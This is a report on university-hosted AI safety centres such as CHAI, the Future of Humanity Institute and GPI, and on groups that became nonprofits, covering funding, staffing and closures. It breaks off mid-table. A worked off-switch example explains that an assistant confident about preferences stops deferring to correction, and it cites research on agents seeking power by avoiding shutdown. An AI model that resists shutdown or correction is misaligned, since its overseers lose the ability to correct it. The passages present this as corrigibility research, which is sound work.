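*CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) lists 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty, about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, roughly 25 of them doctoral students, and a staff of 5. Gifts from organisations and individuals were the centre's main support. Russell holds an endowed chair at Berkeley, so his job does not depend on CHAI's donors.

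CHAI's *Our People* lists professors at Berkeley, Cornell, Michigan and Princeton, including two psychologists. Each professor is presumably paid by their own university, so CHAI can draw on many senior people without paying for most of their time, but it can't tell them what to study. Two of the newer Berkeley faculty work mainly on health and inequality or on public health, so the number of faculty is a poor measure of how many people do alignment research.

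Some of the staff have divided posts. The executive director also runs outreach for the Berkeley AI Research Lab, of which CHAI is part. Russell's executive assistant works inside CHAI but is employed by BERI. Andrew Critch, who founded BERI, is a part-time research scientist at CHAI and spends most of his time running a company called Encultured AI. (The page is partly out of date. It still says that one professor will move to Princeton in July 2018.)

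### The assistance game

CHAI's best-known theoretical idea is an alternative to what Russell calls the standard model, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. If the objective leaves out something people care about, a more capable machine does more damage. Russell's example is a social media system that maximises engagement and, in his view, pushes people towards extremes.

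In his alternative, the machine's objective is to help people get the future they prefer. The machine is explicitly uncertain what that future is, and it treats people's behaviour as evidence of their preferences.

An assistance game turns this into mathematics. A person and a machine both act, and both receive the same payoff

R(s, a, b; θ)

where s is the situation, a is the person's action, b is the machine's action and θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. Because the payoff is shared, the machine gains nothing from pursuing a goal of its own, and the person has a reason to act in ways that teach the machine. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his advisers described this game in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement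 learning.

In 2017 they used a simpler version, the off-switch game, to ask when a machine would let a person turn it off. Suppose a software assistant is deciding whether to book a holiday for its owner. It estimates a 60 percent chance that the owner would like the holiday, worth 10, and a 40 percent chance that the owner would hate it, worth −10. The assistant can book at once, switch itself off, or propose the booking and wait for the owner to either approve it or switch the assistant off.

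| Choice | Owner would like it (60%) | Owner would hate it (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the owner stops the booking in exactly the cases where it would do harm. The assistant leaves the switch alone because the owner's decision gives it information it lacks, not because it has a built-in rule about obeying people. If it were certain that the owner would like the holiday, booking and waiting would both be worth 10, and it would have no reason to wait.

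People also make mistakes. Let p be the assistant's probability that the booking is good, and e the chance that the owner makes the wrong choice in either case. Then waiting is worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

and booking at once is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

Waiting is therefore better than booking when e < 1 − p. With these stakes, the assistant defers only if the owner is less likely than the assistant to be wrong about the booking. If the owner errs 10 percent of the time, waiting is still worth 5, compared with 2 for booking at once.

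But the assistant also learns. Suppose it proposes the holiday and the owner, who errs 10 percent of the time, approves. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the owner really likes such holidays rises to

0.6 × 0.9 ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 93%

The next time the same choice comes up, the assistant estimates only a 7 percent chance that the booking is bad. This is below the owner's error rate, so the assistant books without asking.

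For a holiday, this is probably what the owner wants. For a powerful system, it is the approach's main weakness, because the machine allows itself to be switched off only while it is uncertain about people's preferences. A machine with a bad model of people could become confident about the wrong preferences and stop accepting correction. Russell claims only that such machines are provably beneficial "under some conditions", and says that CHAI was only in the first phase of making the model practical.

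Later work from the centre deals with some of these conditions. A paper by Joar Skalse, Russell, Gleave and others studies how far data about people can determine their preferences when several sets of preferences would explain the same data. If the data cannot distinguish between two sets, observing people for longer does not help. Other members have studied machines that obey only some orders and people who are unsure of their own preferences.

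### How Berkeley shaped the work

Of Hadfield-Menell's three advisers, Russell works on AI in general, while Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan work mainly on robots that learn from people or act alongside them. That robotics work probably influenced the theory, which describes a person and a robot and takes its original name from a method for learning goals from demonstrations. A group of logicians would probably have started elsewhere, as MIRI did.

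Having psychologists in the centre also changed the theory. Early solutions assumed that the person and the robot were perfectly rational and had coordinated in advance. Jaime Fernández Fisac, Hadfield-Menell and other students worked with Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths on a version that used models from cognitive science. In it, the person tries to teach the robot, and the robot knows this and knows that the person is imperfect. The results suggested that such robots collaborate better. The centre could also draw on whole university departments, which a nonprofit could hardly do even if it hired an economist or philosopher. In spring 2020 Russell taught a graduate course with professors of economics and philosophy on how to make decisions for many people who disagree.

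Russell wanted the new model to become normal in AI research instead of staying within a small safety community, so CHAI sent most of its papers to the most selective conferences on AI, machine learning and robotics. This exposed the ideas to many more critics than MIRI's private research had, and presumably favoured problems that fit into a conference paper.

Some of this predates CHAI, which was founded in 2016. Hadfield-Menell began his doctorate in 2013, and the first paper on assistance games appeared in the same year as the founding grant, so he and his advisers had probably done much of the work before the money arrived.

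### Papers

CHAI researchers published 54 papers in the 18 months to the end of 2021. Student researchers published 32 in the 12 months to April 2023, according to *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023). Dividing the renewal's $2.4 million a year by 32 gives about $75,000 a paper, but that figure means little because it leaves out the professors' salaries, other donors' money and the students' own fellowships, as well as everything CHAI did besides publishing.

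The publication lists also include work outside alignment, such as a method for diagnosing hepatitis B and *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, a test of models' general knowledge that companies later used to advertise their systems. Some papers appear more than once. One by Paria Rashidinejad and colleagues, on learning from previously collected data, is in the 2022 report as both a preprint and a conference paper, and in the 2023 report as a journal article.

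Credit is hard to divide even for the most relevant papers. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves that, in many environments, most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. CHAI lists it because two of the five authors, Rohin Shah and Critch, belonged to the centre. The lead author, Alexander Turner, became a research fellow there in 2022, after the paper came out. CHAI also lists a paper on a simple strategy that beats superhuman Go programs. One of its authors, Adam Gleave, had by then founded FAR.AI, which could reasonably count the same paper.

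The reports give no citation counts and do not sort papers by topic, so they can't show how much of the output was theory or whether it influenced anyone. Attendance at CHAI's workshops is slightly better evidence that the centre drew people into the field. More than 150 people from over 100 institutions attended the 2021 workshop online, and more than 200 attended the June 2023 workshop, the largest so far.

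### Graduates

Russell's 2022 report says six students completed doctorates in the 18 months it covers. One, Karthika Mohan, was a postdoc who had earned her doctorate at another university, so the correct number seems to be five. The 2023 report names four more, who went to DeepMind, FAR.AI, a postdoc at Berkeley and a professorship at Carnegie Mellon.

CHAI's alumni page gives a longer view. It lists 15 former doctoral students, though one or two may have left without finishing.

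| First or current employer listed | Number | Former students |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 | Two at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI, one each at Meta, Cruise and Hortus AI |
| Nonprofits | 5 | Two at FAR.AI, one each at the Center for AI Safety, METR and MATS |
| Universities | 3 | Professors at MIT, Princeton and Stanford |

At least seven of the 15 went to jobs plainly about AI safety: the five at nonprofits, Shah on DeepMind's safety team and Sam Toyer on OpenAI's. This fits Open Philanthropy's hope for more researchers in the field. Only three are professors, so CHAI has mostly trained people for other kinds of employer. Two of the five at nonprofits, Gleave and Dan Hendrycks, run their organisations, which supports Gleave's view that a doctorate is good preparation for leading research.

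The few who became professors may matter disproportionately because they train students of their own. Hadfield-Menell supervised Julian Yocum at MIT, and Yocum then came to CHAI for his doctorate in 2024. Dorsa Sadigh left Berkeley for Stanford in 2017 and supervised Erdem Bıyık, who later did a postdoc at CHAI and became a professor at the University of Southern California.

The 13 alumni whose dates the page lists spent an average of about five and a half years as doctoral students. Few students therefore start and finish within a donor's five-year grant, and none do within a one-year grant.

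### Other hosted groups

CHAI is unusual in having had two five-year grants. Most university groups rely on smaller and less certain sums. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lets readers compare several groups, though not CHAI, in a single funding round, in which evaluators advised Jaan Tallinn on where to give. In a matching pledge, Tallinn pays only if other donors give too.

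| Group | University | Recommended in 2025 | Part that needed matching | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS) | Charles University, Prague | $706,000 | $306,000 | Epistea, an outside association |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Oxford | $311,000 | None | A university trust fund |
| Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | Berkeley | $141,000 | None | BERI |
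| Toronto NLP Group for AI Safety | Toronto | $101,000 | $51,000 | University |

ACS and the Toronto group are the closest comparisons with CHAI, because the other two work mainly on policy and security. ACS studies systems in which many people and AI agents interact. The funding recommended for ACS was less than a third of what CHAI's renewal provided each year, and only $400,000 of it was certain. That might pay for a few researchers for a year, but it could hardly support a doctoral programme. Three evaluators on a single track recommended $689,000, nearly all of the total, while the six on the main track recommended $17,000.

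Funding for ACS goes to Epistea rather than the university, so it presumably avoids the university's overhead and payroll rules. But ACS gets less protection from its university than CHAI gets from Berkeley, because a university has less reason to protect a group whose grants it doesn't receive. The Toronto group's funding goes through its university, and it receives a seventh as much.

Universities together received very little in this round. Tallinn's evaluators recommended about $34 million in grants, of which the listed grants directly to universities total $582,000, or 1.7 percent. They recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI alone. Some universities may not have applied, and donors can also fund university groups through BERI and similar charities.

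Counting output would not make these centres much easier to compare. The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon is closer to CHAI in subject. In 2022 its director, Vincent Conitzer, wrote a paper with Russell and three others on teams whose members share a payoff and all use the same strategy. They proved that if no small change to the shared strategy helps the team, no single member can help it by switching to a different one. Both centres could list a paper like this. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge also covers pandemics and environmental disasters, so its total output would be a poor measure of its alignment work.

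### What the same people would have done elsewhere

Grant and output records show what people did with a centre's money but not what they would have done without it. Abbeel had been a professor at Berkeley since 2008 and would probably have published most of his robotics papers anyway. Before CHAI, Russell was worried about advanced AI, had students and had raised some money. Nobody has measured CHAI's contribution, which is the difference between its record and what these people would have produced without it.

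Shah is a good example of the difficulty. He spent the first years of his doctorate on program synthesis (the automatic writing of software) and joined CHAI in his fourth year, having already decided that aligned AI was important. The centre let him change subject without changing university. Without CHAI, he might have stayed in his old field, or left for a nonprofit and started on alignment sooner.

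A donor also has to consider what the same money would have bought at a nonprofit. If a researcher there costs $200,000 a year, the renewal's $2.4 million would have paid for 12 full-time staff. At Berkeley it helped support about 30 students and postdocs, who also had other sources of income. They had access to the professors and departments around them but were still learning. The nonprofit might well have produced more alignment research in the first two years, but it would probably have trained fewer people who went on to lead their own groups.

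CHAI could compare the students who joined with those who had an offer and went elsewhere, and check how many in each group were working on alignment five years later. Open Philanthropy could make the same comparison between professors whose proposals for a centre it funded and those whose proposals it turned down. The groups would be small, and students with several offers are not typical, but even a rough comparison would be better evidence of a centre's effect than another count of papers.

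## The history of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford

CHAI's main risk is losing its donors' funding, but the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford left much of its largest grant unspent. The university closed FHI on 16 April 2024.

FHI was a hosted centre inside Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, including existential risks. It became one of the first university groups to work on alignment. The faculty has said almost nothing in public, and most of what outsiders know about FHI's history comes from two writers. Anders Sandberg, a researcher there from 2006 until it closed, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). The journalist Tom Ough interviewed many former staff for a book chapter, *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025).

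### What Oxford gave it

Oxford first contributed by providing a donor, James Martin, an entrepreneur who wrote about the future of technology and was planning to fund research at the university. Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow in the philosophy faculty, heard about this from a colleague and made his case to Oxford's fundraising office. According to FHI legend, the university also seated the two men together at a dinner, though Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, its largest donation up to then. A small part of this paid for Bostrom and a few researchers for three years.

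The Oxford Martin School, which distributed Martin's money, kept extending the grant. Until 2016 it supplied about 60 percent of FHI's funding. Private donors and the insurance company Amlin each supplied about 20 percent.

Oxford also gave FHI room to study subjects that many academics then thought ridiculous, such as copying a human mind onto a computer. FHI's staff did not have to teach, and for years they shared a building with a centre for practical ethics that was sympathetic to their work. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom complained of Oxford's "thousand meetings, thousand emails, thousand rules" but praised its "hiding places for fragile weeds to bloom".

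Oxford's name was useful for alignment research in particular. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Many AI practitioners doubted there was any real science in the subject, so FHI's researchers began publishing at AI conferences. Jan Leike, who spent time at FHI, later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models using people's judgements of the models' answers.

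FHI at first had to behave like an ordinary academic group. It had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom, and they felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise. In under two years they published 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters, some of them mainly to meet grant requirements.

Few of FHI's researchers got the job security that universities can offer. FHI used contracts of two or three years, because Sandberg thought it "basically impossible" to fire anyone at Oxford, and it offered extensions to perhaps 30 percent of the people it hired. The short contracts let FHI take chances on unusual candidates, but they must have put off some who already had permanent jobs.

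### Growth inside a philosophy faculty

FHI grew quickly after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of AI that far exceeds human ability, became a bestseller in 2014. Open Philanthropy granted it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was the largest in the faculty's history and more than three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had together given FHI by 2016.

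At its peak the institute had about 40 staff. Most of its researchers were not philosophers. The institute started a two-year programme for young researchers, paid for doctoral scholarships, and set up teams on AI governance and biological risks.

All of them still had to be hired through Oxford, at Oxford's salaries. Sandberg reports that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose home discipline belonged to another faculty, and that it struggled to hire anyone without a conventional academic career. He attributes the unspent money from the 2018 grant to the faculty's limited capacity to process hires and its later hiring freezes.

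Spending was slow too. In one case, after the funder and the university had both approved a small grant, an FHI administrator had to read and write 308 emails before the money reached FHI's account in the faculty. At five minutes an email, this would take about 26 hours. FHI's staff jokingly adopted "the Oxford" as a unit of administrative work equal to 308 emails.

The institute coped partly by overworking its administrators, which no organisation can do for long. According to Bostrom, one administrator, Tanya Singh, worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time.

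The clearest example of research that FHI lost to administrative obstacles came during the pandemic. Jan Kulveit, a researcher there, led a project that forecast the first wave of COVID-19. He wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn governments about a possible second wave, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. But the grant would have been too difficult for Oxford to accept, partly because Kulveit planned to hire software engineers from outside the university, and the expansion never happened. Support nonprofits such as BERI exist to make this kind of hire, but it is unclear whether anyone asked one to take the money.

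### From the freeze to the closure

In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. It occasionally relaxed the hiring freeze after negotiations, but never for long. The freeze at FHI lasted for years while another institute in the same faculty went on recruiting, so the pandemic, which led many universities to stop hiring in 2020, cannot explain it.

The freeze was especially damaging because FHI's contracts were short. If all 40 staff had contracts averaging two and a half years, about 16 would have run out each year, so the institute could shrink without the faculty dismissing anyone. By June 2022 it had only as many staff as in 2017. Its largest team, which worked on AI governance, had left in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit.

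FHI asked Open Philanthropy to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor, who runs the university, to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that Oxford took this badly. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the programme for young researchers, resigned and sent Bostrom a letter criticising his management. Cotton-Barratt shared the letter with colleagues and some allies, and someone passed it to the faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but said it set FHI back administratively by about a year.

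When Singh left in June 2022, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of Singh's hours. FHI had by then moved into an office building shared with effective altruism nonprofits. University rules barred FHI's staff, but not the nonprofits' staff, from using the nap room.

In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for an email he had written in 1996, which said that black people were less intelligent than white people and included a racial slur. The university suspended him while it investigated, and he could not contact colleagues or work for FHI. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. FHI had gone seven months without its director when it badly needed someone to negotiate for it.

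Senior staff considered several ways to save the institute:

- Bostrom could direct research while a chief executive managed everything else.
- FHI could join one of Oxford's colleges, which run many of their own affairs.
- It could move to the Faculty of Physics, an option that reached the stage of talks.
- It could leave Oxford altogether.

None of this happened. Staff suspected the philosophers of blocking the move to physics, but Ough gives no evidence beyond their suspicion. The staff were reluctant to leave because they valued the connection with Oxford.

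In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come about his computer.

### Why relations broke down

Bostrom mainly blames the faculty's bureaucracy for the Future of Humanity Institute's closure. He described a growing "pressure to conform" and then "a death by bureaucracy" in a statement quoted in the Oxford Times article *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*. The institute's closing statement blamed "increasing administrative headwinds", and Sandberg's report describes a gradual suffocation.

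The 308 emails and the forecasting project support this view, but slow paperwork does not fully explain the freeze. The faculty had housed FHI for 15 years and then chose to stop it from hiring. Staff told Ough that relations worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018, the same year as the £13.3 million grant. The chair declined to be interviewed.

Sandberg also thinks that FHI became too big. In a passage reproduced in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he compares Oxford to a coral reef full of holes where colourful fish can hide, and FHI to a fish that outgrew its hole and had to either become exposed or upset its neighbours by enlarging it.

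Other former staff put much of the blame on FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who joined as an administrator in 2011, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When he arrived, his colleagues saw the faculty's head of administration as an enemy. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him monthly and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted if it followed procedures it had been ignoring. The head of administration later worked overtime to help the institute meet its deadlines.

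The faculty's complaints were mostly about small things. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. Ough's earlier article, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, describes how FHI bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty with the monthly bill.

Cotton-Barratt's letter made a similar criticism of the leadership. He praised Bostrom's intellectual guidance but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg partly agrees and concedes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics" and made serious mistakes in communicating with the rest of Oxford. This concession is more credible than his complaints about the faculty, because he was writing a fond tribute and had little reason to criticise his own side.

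Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is also strong, since he describes a specific change and its results. But he worked at FHI when it was much smaller, and his job was to manage these relations, so he may overestimate what good manners could have achieved once it had 40 staff and £13.3 million to spend.

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, thinks the faculty's "currency" was papers in prestigious journals that other academics cited, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers did not seem to have much regard for the institute. A commenter on another forum discussion, *FHI has shut down yesterday*, sympathised with Oxford because the line between research and activism at FHI had become blurred.

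Bowerman's explanation is the best account of why FHI's success made things worse. When FHI was poor, it had to write the kind of papers that philosophers respect. Later donors asked for much less, and its research drifted away from what the faculty rewarded just as the institute was creating more work for the faculty's administrators. Because the faculty got little it valued from FHI, it had less reason to put up with unpaid SIM card bills. The other explanations are compatible with this one, and all are probably partly true.

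The 1996 email does not explain the breakdown well, because the freeze began more than two years before the email became public. Another commenter in that discussion, whom Oxford had consulted during a review of FHI's position, says relations were already "highly dysfunctional". The email may still have made a rescue less likely.

### Oxford's account

Oxford answered Ough's detailed questions with a general statement that it regularly considers the best structures for research, that it had decided to close FHI "after such consideration", and that the institute had made an important contribution to its field. Bostrom says the university gave him a more specific reason, that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. He asked whether the email had played a part and says he was told it had not, an account Oxford has not contradicted.

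Because of this silence, nobody outside the faculty knows what it intended when it imposed the freeze. The silence does not amount to an admission, since universities seldom discuss such matters in public. A faculty that had stifled FHI out of jealousy would have good reason to say nothing, but so would one with legitimate complaints about named employees.

Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, promising a community for "big-picture thinking" about AI. The lab had entirely new staff and paid much more attention to classical philosophy than FHI had. The faculty does not seem to have objected to the subject itself, though it may have disliked how FHI studied it.

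The insiders' accounts are probably reliable on dates, grants and the number of emails, which other people at FHI could check. They are much less reliable on motives. Every former staff member Ough interviewed for his article believed the university had intended the freeze to stifle FHI, but they had all suffered from it and none of them had taken part in the decision.

Whoever was at fault, FHI's closure shows donors that a grant cannot protect a centre once its host university has lost patience, because the university controls the centre's hiring and accounts. Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest donor, appealed to the head of the university but could not win FHI more freedom. One closure cannot show how often this happens, however, and CHAI has operated at Berkeley since 2016 without any comparable public dispute.

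### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is a closer comparison because it belonged to the same faculty as FHI and also relied on Open Philanthropy. GPI opened in 2018 to study how people can do the most good, using philosophy, economics and psychology. Some of its work was theoretical alignment research. Elliott Thornley, for example, studied how to build AI agents that allow people to shut them down. He proposed giving the agents incomplete preferences, so that for some pairs of outcomes they neither prefer one nor regard the two as equally good.

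| | FHI | GPI |
|---|---|---|
| Years open | 2005–2024 | 2018–2025 |
| Host | Faculty of Philosophy | Faculty of Philosophy, with the Department of Economics as a partner |
| Directors | Nick Bostrom | Hilary Greaves, then Eva Vivalt |
| Typical contract | 2–3 years | 4 years for a senior fellow in economics |
| Typical output | Books, new concepts, policy advice and papers | Journal articles and working papers |
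| Reason given for closing | Lack of capacity to manage it, according to Bostrom | None |

GPI was easier for a university to understand. Its researchers published in leading journals such as *Ethics* and *Econometrica*, and graduates of its economics training programme went on to places such as MIT, Stanford and Chicago. FHI struggled to appoint senior people from outside philosophy, whereas GPI had a partner for such hiring. Its job notice, *Senior Research Fellow in Economics*, offers the post jointly with Oxford's economics department.

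The Global Priorities Institute received its money in smaller amounts. Longterm Wiki's *Global Priorities Institute* lists a grant of £2,410,953 over five years, and Good Ventures lists another of £2,391,333 over four. Open Philanthropy also recommended £2,065,000 for operating costs and later added £2,395,000 for the same purpose. These four grants total about £9.3 million, less than FHI received in a single grant in 2018.

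GPI also kept part of its administration outside the university. The £2,065,000 went through the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, and the later grant was split between the charity and Oxford. Another outside body, the Forethought Foundation, paid visiting fellows' stipends, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Current job openings*. Both arrangements presumably spared the faculty some work.

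GPI was also able to change directors. Hilary Greaves led it for its first few years. Her successor, Vivalt, wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she had taken leave from the University of Toronto and planned to return in the autumn to teach. FHI's staff discussed taking management away from Bostrom but never did.

For several years the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) seemed to show that an institute with interests similar to FHI's could get along with the faculty. Ough's chapter still describes it as having survived the bureaucracy. But GPI closed at the end of July 2025, about 15 months after FHI. Its closing page lists its publications and the universities that took its economics trainees, but doesn't explain the decision. Its grants may have run out, the faculty may have wanted it gone, or its own staff may have preferred to work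 elsewhere, but no public evidence favours any of these explanations.

The closure of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) weakens the argument that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) would have survived if it had been more cooperative. GPI did what FHI's critics recommended and lasted seven years, while FHI lasted nineteen. But GPI could hire under the same faculty rules, which suggests that the rules alone did not cause FHI's hiring freeze.

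By 2025 the philosophers Toby Ord, from FHI, and William MacAskill, from GPI, were working at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the arrival of superintelligent AI. Its office is in Oxford, but it is not affiliated with the university.

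## Case histories of groups that left universities to become nonprofits

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then the largest team at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), left Oxford in 2021, three years before FHI closed. GovAI now has about as many staff as FHI had at its peak. Two other nonprofits also began with ties to universities. FAR.AI's founder was a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and MATS, which trains new alignment researchers, started under the name of a Stanford initiative.

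Only GovAI is strictly a spin-out, because its people left a university group together. FAR.AI's founder finished a degree and then started a new organization, and MATS seems to have received little from Stanford beyond a name.

### The Centre for the Governance of AI

GovAI studies how governments and companies should manage AI, so its history is better evidence about organisations than about alignment theory. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded it in 2018. According to GovAI, it succeeded a research group that started at Yale in 2016 and an Oxford programme from 2017.

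The chance of a senior role at DeepMind for Dafoe prompted GovAI to leave Oxford, according to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and told GovAI that its status as an Oxford centre depended on his not doing so. GovAI had already considered setting up a nonprofit, partly because administrative overhead would be much lower, and most of its members already worked at other institutions.

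This account comes only from GovAI. The announcement does not mention the hiring freeze at FHI, which was probably part of the reason GovAI left Oxford. In GovAI's annual report for 2021, the new acting director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote that the move had given the centre more flexibility in hiring and fundraising.

After leaving Oxford, GovAI at first relied on the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the same building, to act as its fiscal sponsor and handle its administration. GovAI raised $3.8 million for the next few years, mostly from donors who already funded the field. By July 2022 it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. At least one donor had avoided Oxford's accounts before the split. Longterm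 Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI* lists a $17,000 grant from 2021 that went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI).

GovAI kept many ties to Oxford at first. Its relaunch announcement listed its address as the building that housed FHI and the Global Priorities Institute, and Garfinkel was still a research fellow at FHI. GovAI had 10 core team members and 18 affiliates.

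Because Dafoe worked at DeepMind, a reader of the first announcement asked how GovAI could study the regulation of AI companies if an employee of one of them helped to lead it. GovAI replied that people would withdraw from decisions in which they had a clear conflict, and that it was aiming for a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia. Dafoe, whom GovAI had first announced as a co-leader, became its president and an adviser instead, and he left the board in 2024. GovAI had left its university partly to keep Dafoe, a founder, but his role became marginal within three years.

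GovAI had described its fiscal sponsorship as temporary, but it did not leave its last sponsor, Effective Ventures, until 2024. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) calls this a second spin-out. To take over the sponsor's work, GovAI had to set up legal entities in two countries, turn its advisory board into a formal one and more than double its operations team.

GovAI has grown quickly since leaving Oxford, from about 20 staff at the start of 2024 to 40 at the end of 2025. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts spending that year at $11.9 million, almost twice the 2024 figure. About a fifth of this, $2.4 million, went on facilities and equipment, including the one-off cost of fitting out a new London office. At Oxford, much of that would have been part of the university's overhead. GovAI now pays these bills directly instead of paying overhead charges, and it is unclear whether the total is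 lower.

GovAI left the shared building when it moved to London in April 2025. Its remaining ties to Oxford are mostly personal. Toby Ord, for example, sits on GovAI's board and has a post at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

### FAR.AI

Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, did his doctorate under Stuart Russell on an Open Philanthropy fellowship, according to Foresight Institute's *Adam Gleave*. The Org's *Adam Gleave*, a career directory page, lists him at CHAI from August 2017 to December 2022. FAR.AI began in July 2022, so he seems to have founded it while he was still a student.

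Gleave does not seem to have had a dispute with Berkeley, and CHAI continued as before. He was at the end of his doctorate and had to find another job anyway. He probably created a nonprofit because a new assistant professor, relying mostly on students, would have struggled to run projects as large as FAR.AI's.

It is unclear who paid for FAR.AI's first year. By late 2023, according to Longterm Wiki, the organization had 12 staff, had produced 13 academic papers and ran a shared office in Berkeley for people working on AI safety.

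FAR.AI has stayed close to CHAI. Gleave lists himself as an organiser of CHAI's workshops in 2022 and 2023, and he had left by the time of the second. He also wrote several papers with Russell as a student, but those are evidence only of a good relationship before he left.

The organisation's aims have broadened. Gleave's profile describes a nonprofit that incubates new alignment research agendas, while its home page, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, also mentions "pathways to real-world adoption" and a chief growth officer. A university group could hardly have made this change, but a theorist who joined for the original mission might see it as a loss.

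### MATS

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) started MATS, short for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars", as a six-week trial in late 2021. SERI asked the mentors of an introductory course on AI safety to suggest promising participants, interviewed them and paid those it chose to work ten hours a week. Each participant explained and extended an existing piece of research in writing. The researcher Evan Hubinger mentored all of them and used their work to decide who would go on to two months of original research.

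The programme at first covered only alignment theory, which an organiser at SERI defined as work that reasons about alignment "from first principles" without running experiments.

BERI handled the programme's finances from the start, and a second charity, AI Safety Support, later received part of the money. Stanford does not appear among the recipients of the main grants. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, which covers the second cohort, describes the programme's purpose as connecting scholars with researchers in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research* records the first grant to MATS as an independent charity.

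| Cohort | Date | Donor and recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 2021 | Open Philanthropy to BERI | $195,000 |
| Second | April 2022 | Open Philanthropy to BERI | $1,008,127 |
| Third | November 2022 | Open Philanthropy to BERI | $2,047,268 |
| Third | November 2022 | Open Philanthropy to AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 |
| Fourth | June 2023 | Open Philanthropy to BERI | $428,942 |
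| Fourth | June 2023 | Open Philanthropy to AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 |
| Not stated | After June 2023 | Open Philanthropy to BERI | $2,641,368 |
| Sixth and seventh | June 2024 | Open Philanthropy to MATS Research | $3,382,029 |

The grants for the first four cohorts name SERI, and the later ones do not. By December 2023, *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues, 2023) was calling the programme "formerly SERI MATS". It is unclear why MATS dropped SERI from its name, but the change may have been little more than a correction, since SERI had never held the main grants.

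In 2024, its first year as a separate charity, MATS received about $6.2 million in cash. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million for 2025. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, which are closely linked, supplied 96 percent of the 2025 total, so MATS now operates independently of a university but relies almost completely on one group of donors.

The trial seems to have had 10 to 15 participants. The fourth cohort had 60 scholars, and recent cohorts have had about 120, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a survey of former participants. MATS now has more than 45 staff. One lectures at Cambridge and several are doctoral students at Oxford or Berkeley, but these are individual ties. The two founders are no longer connected to Stanford.

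The clearest loss is the focus on theory. The programme now also covers interpretability, governance and security, and the survey analysis gives its initials a new meaning, "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security". Leaving SERI probably did not cause this change, because most AI safety research had become experimental by then, and a programme that wants to place its graduates in jobs has to cover the fields that are hiring.

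### The seven advantages compared

The first four rows of the table are advantages that universities usually offer, and the last three are those of nonprofits.

| Advantage | GovAI | FAR.AI | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure long-term posts | GovAI offers one-year posts, a few followed by longer ones | Gleave had only a student post to give up, as The Org shows | MATS extends over 80% of fellowships, by 6 to 12 months |
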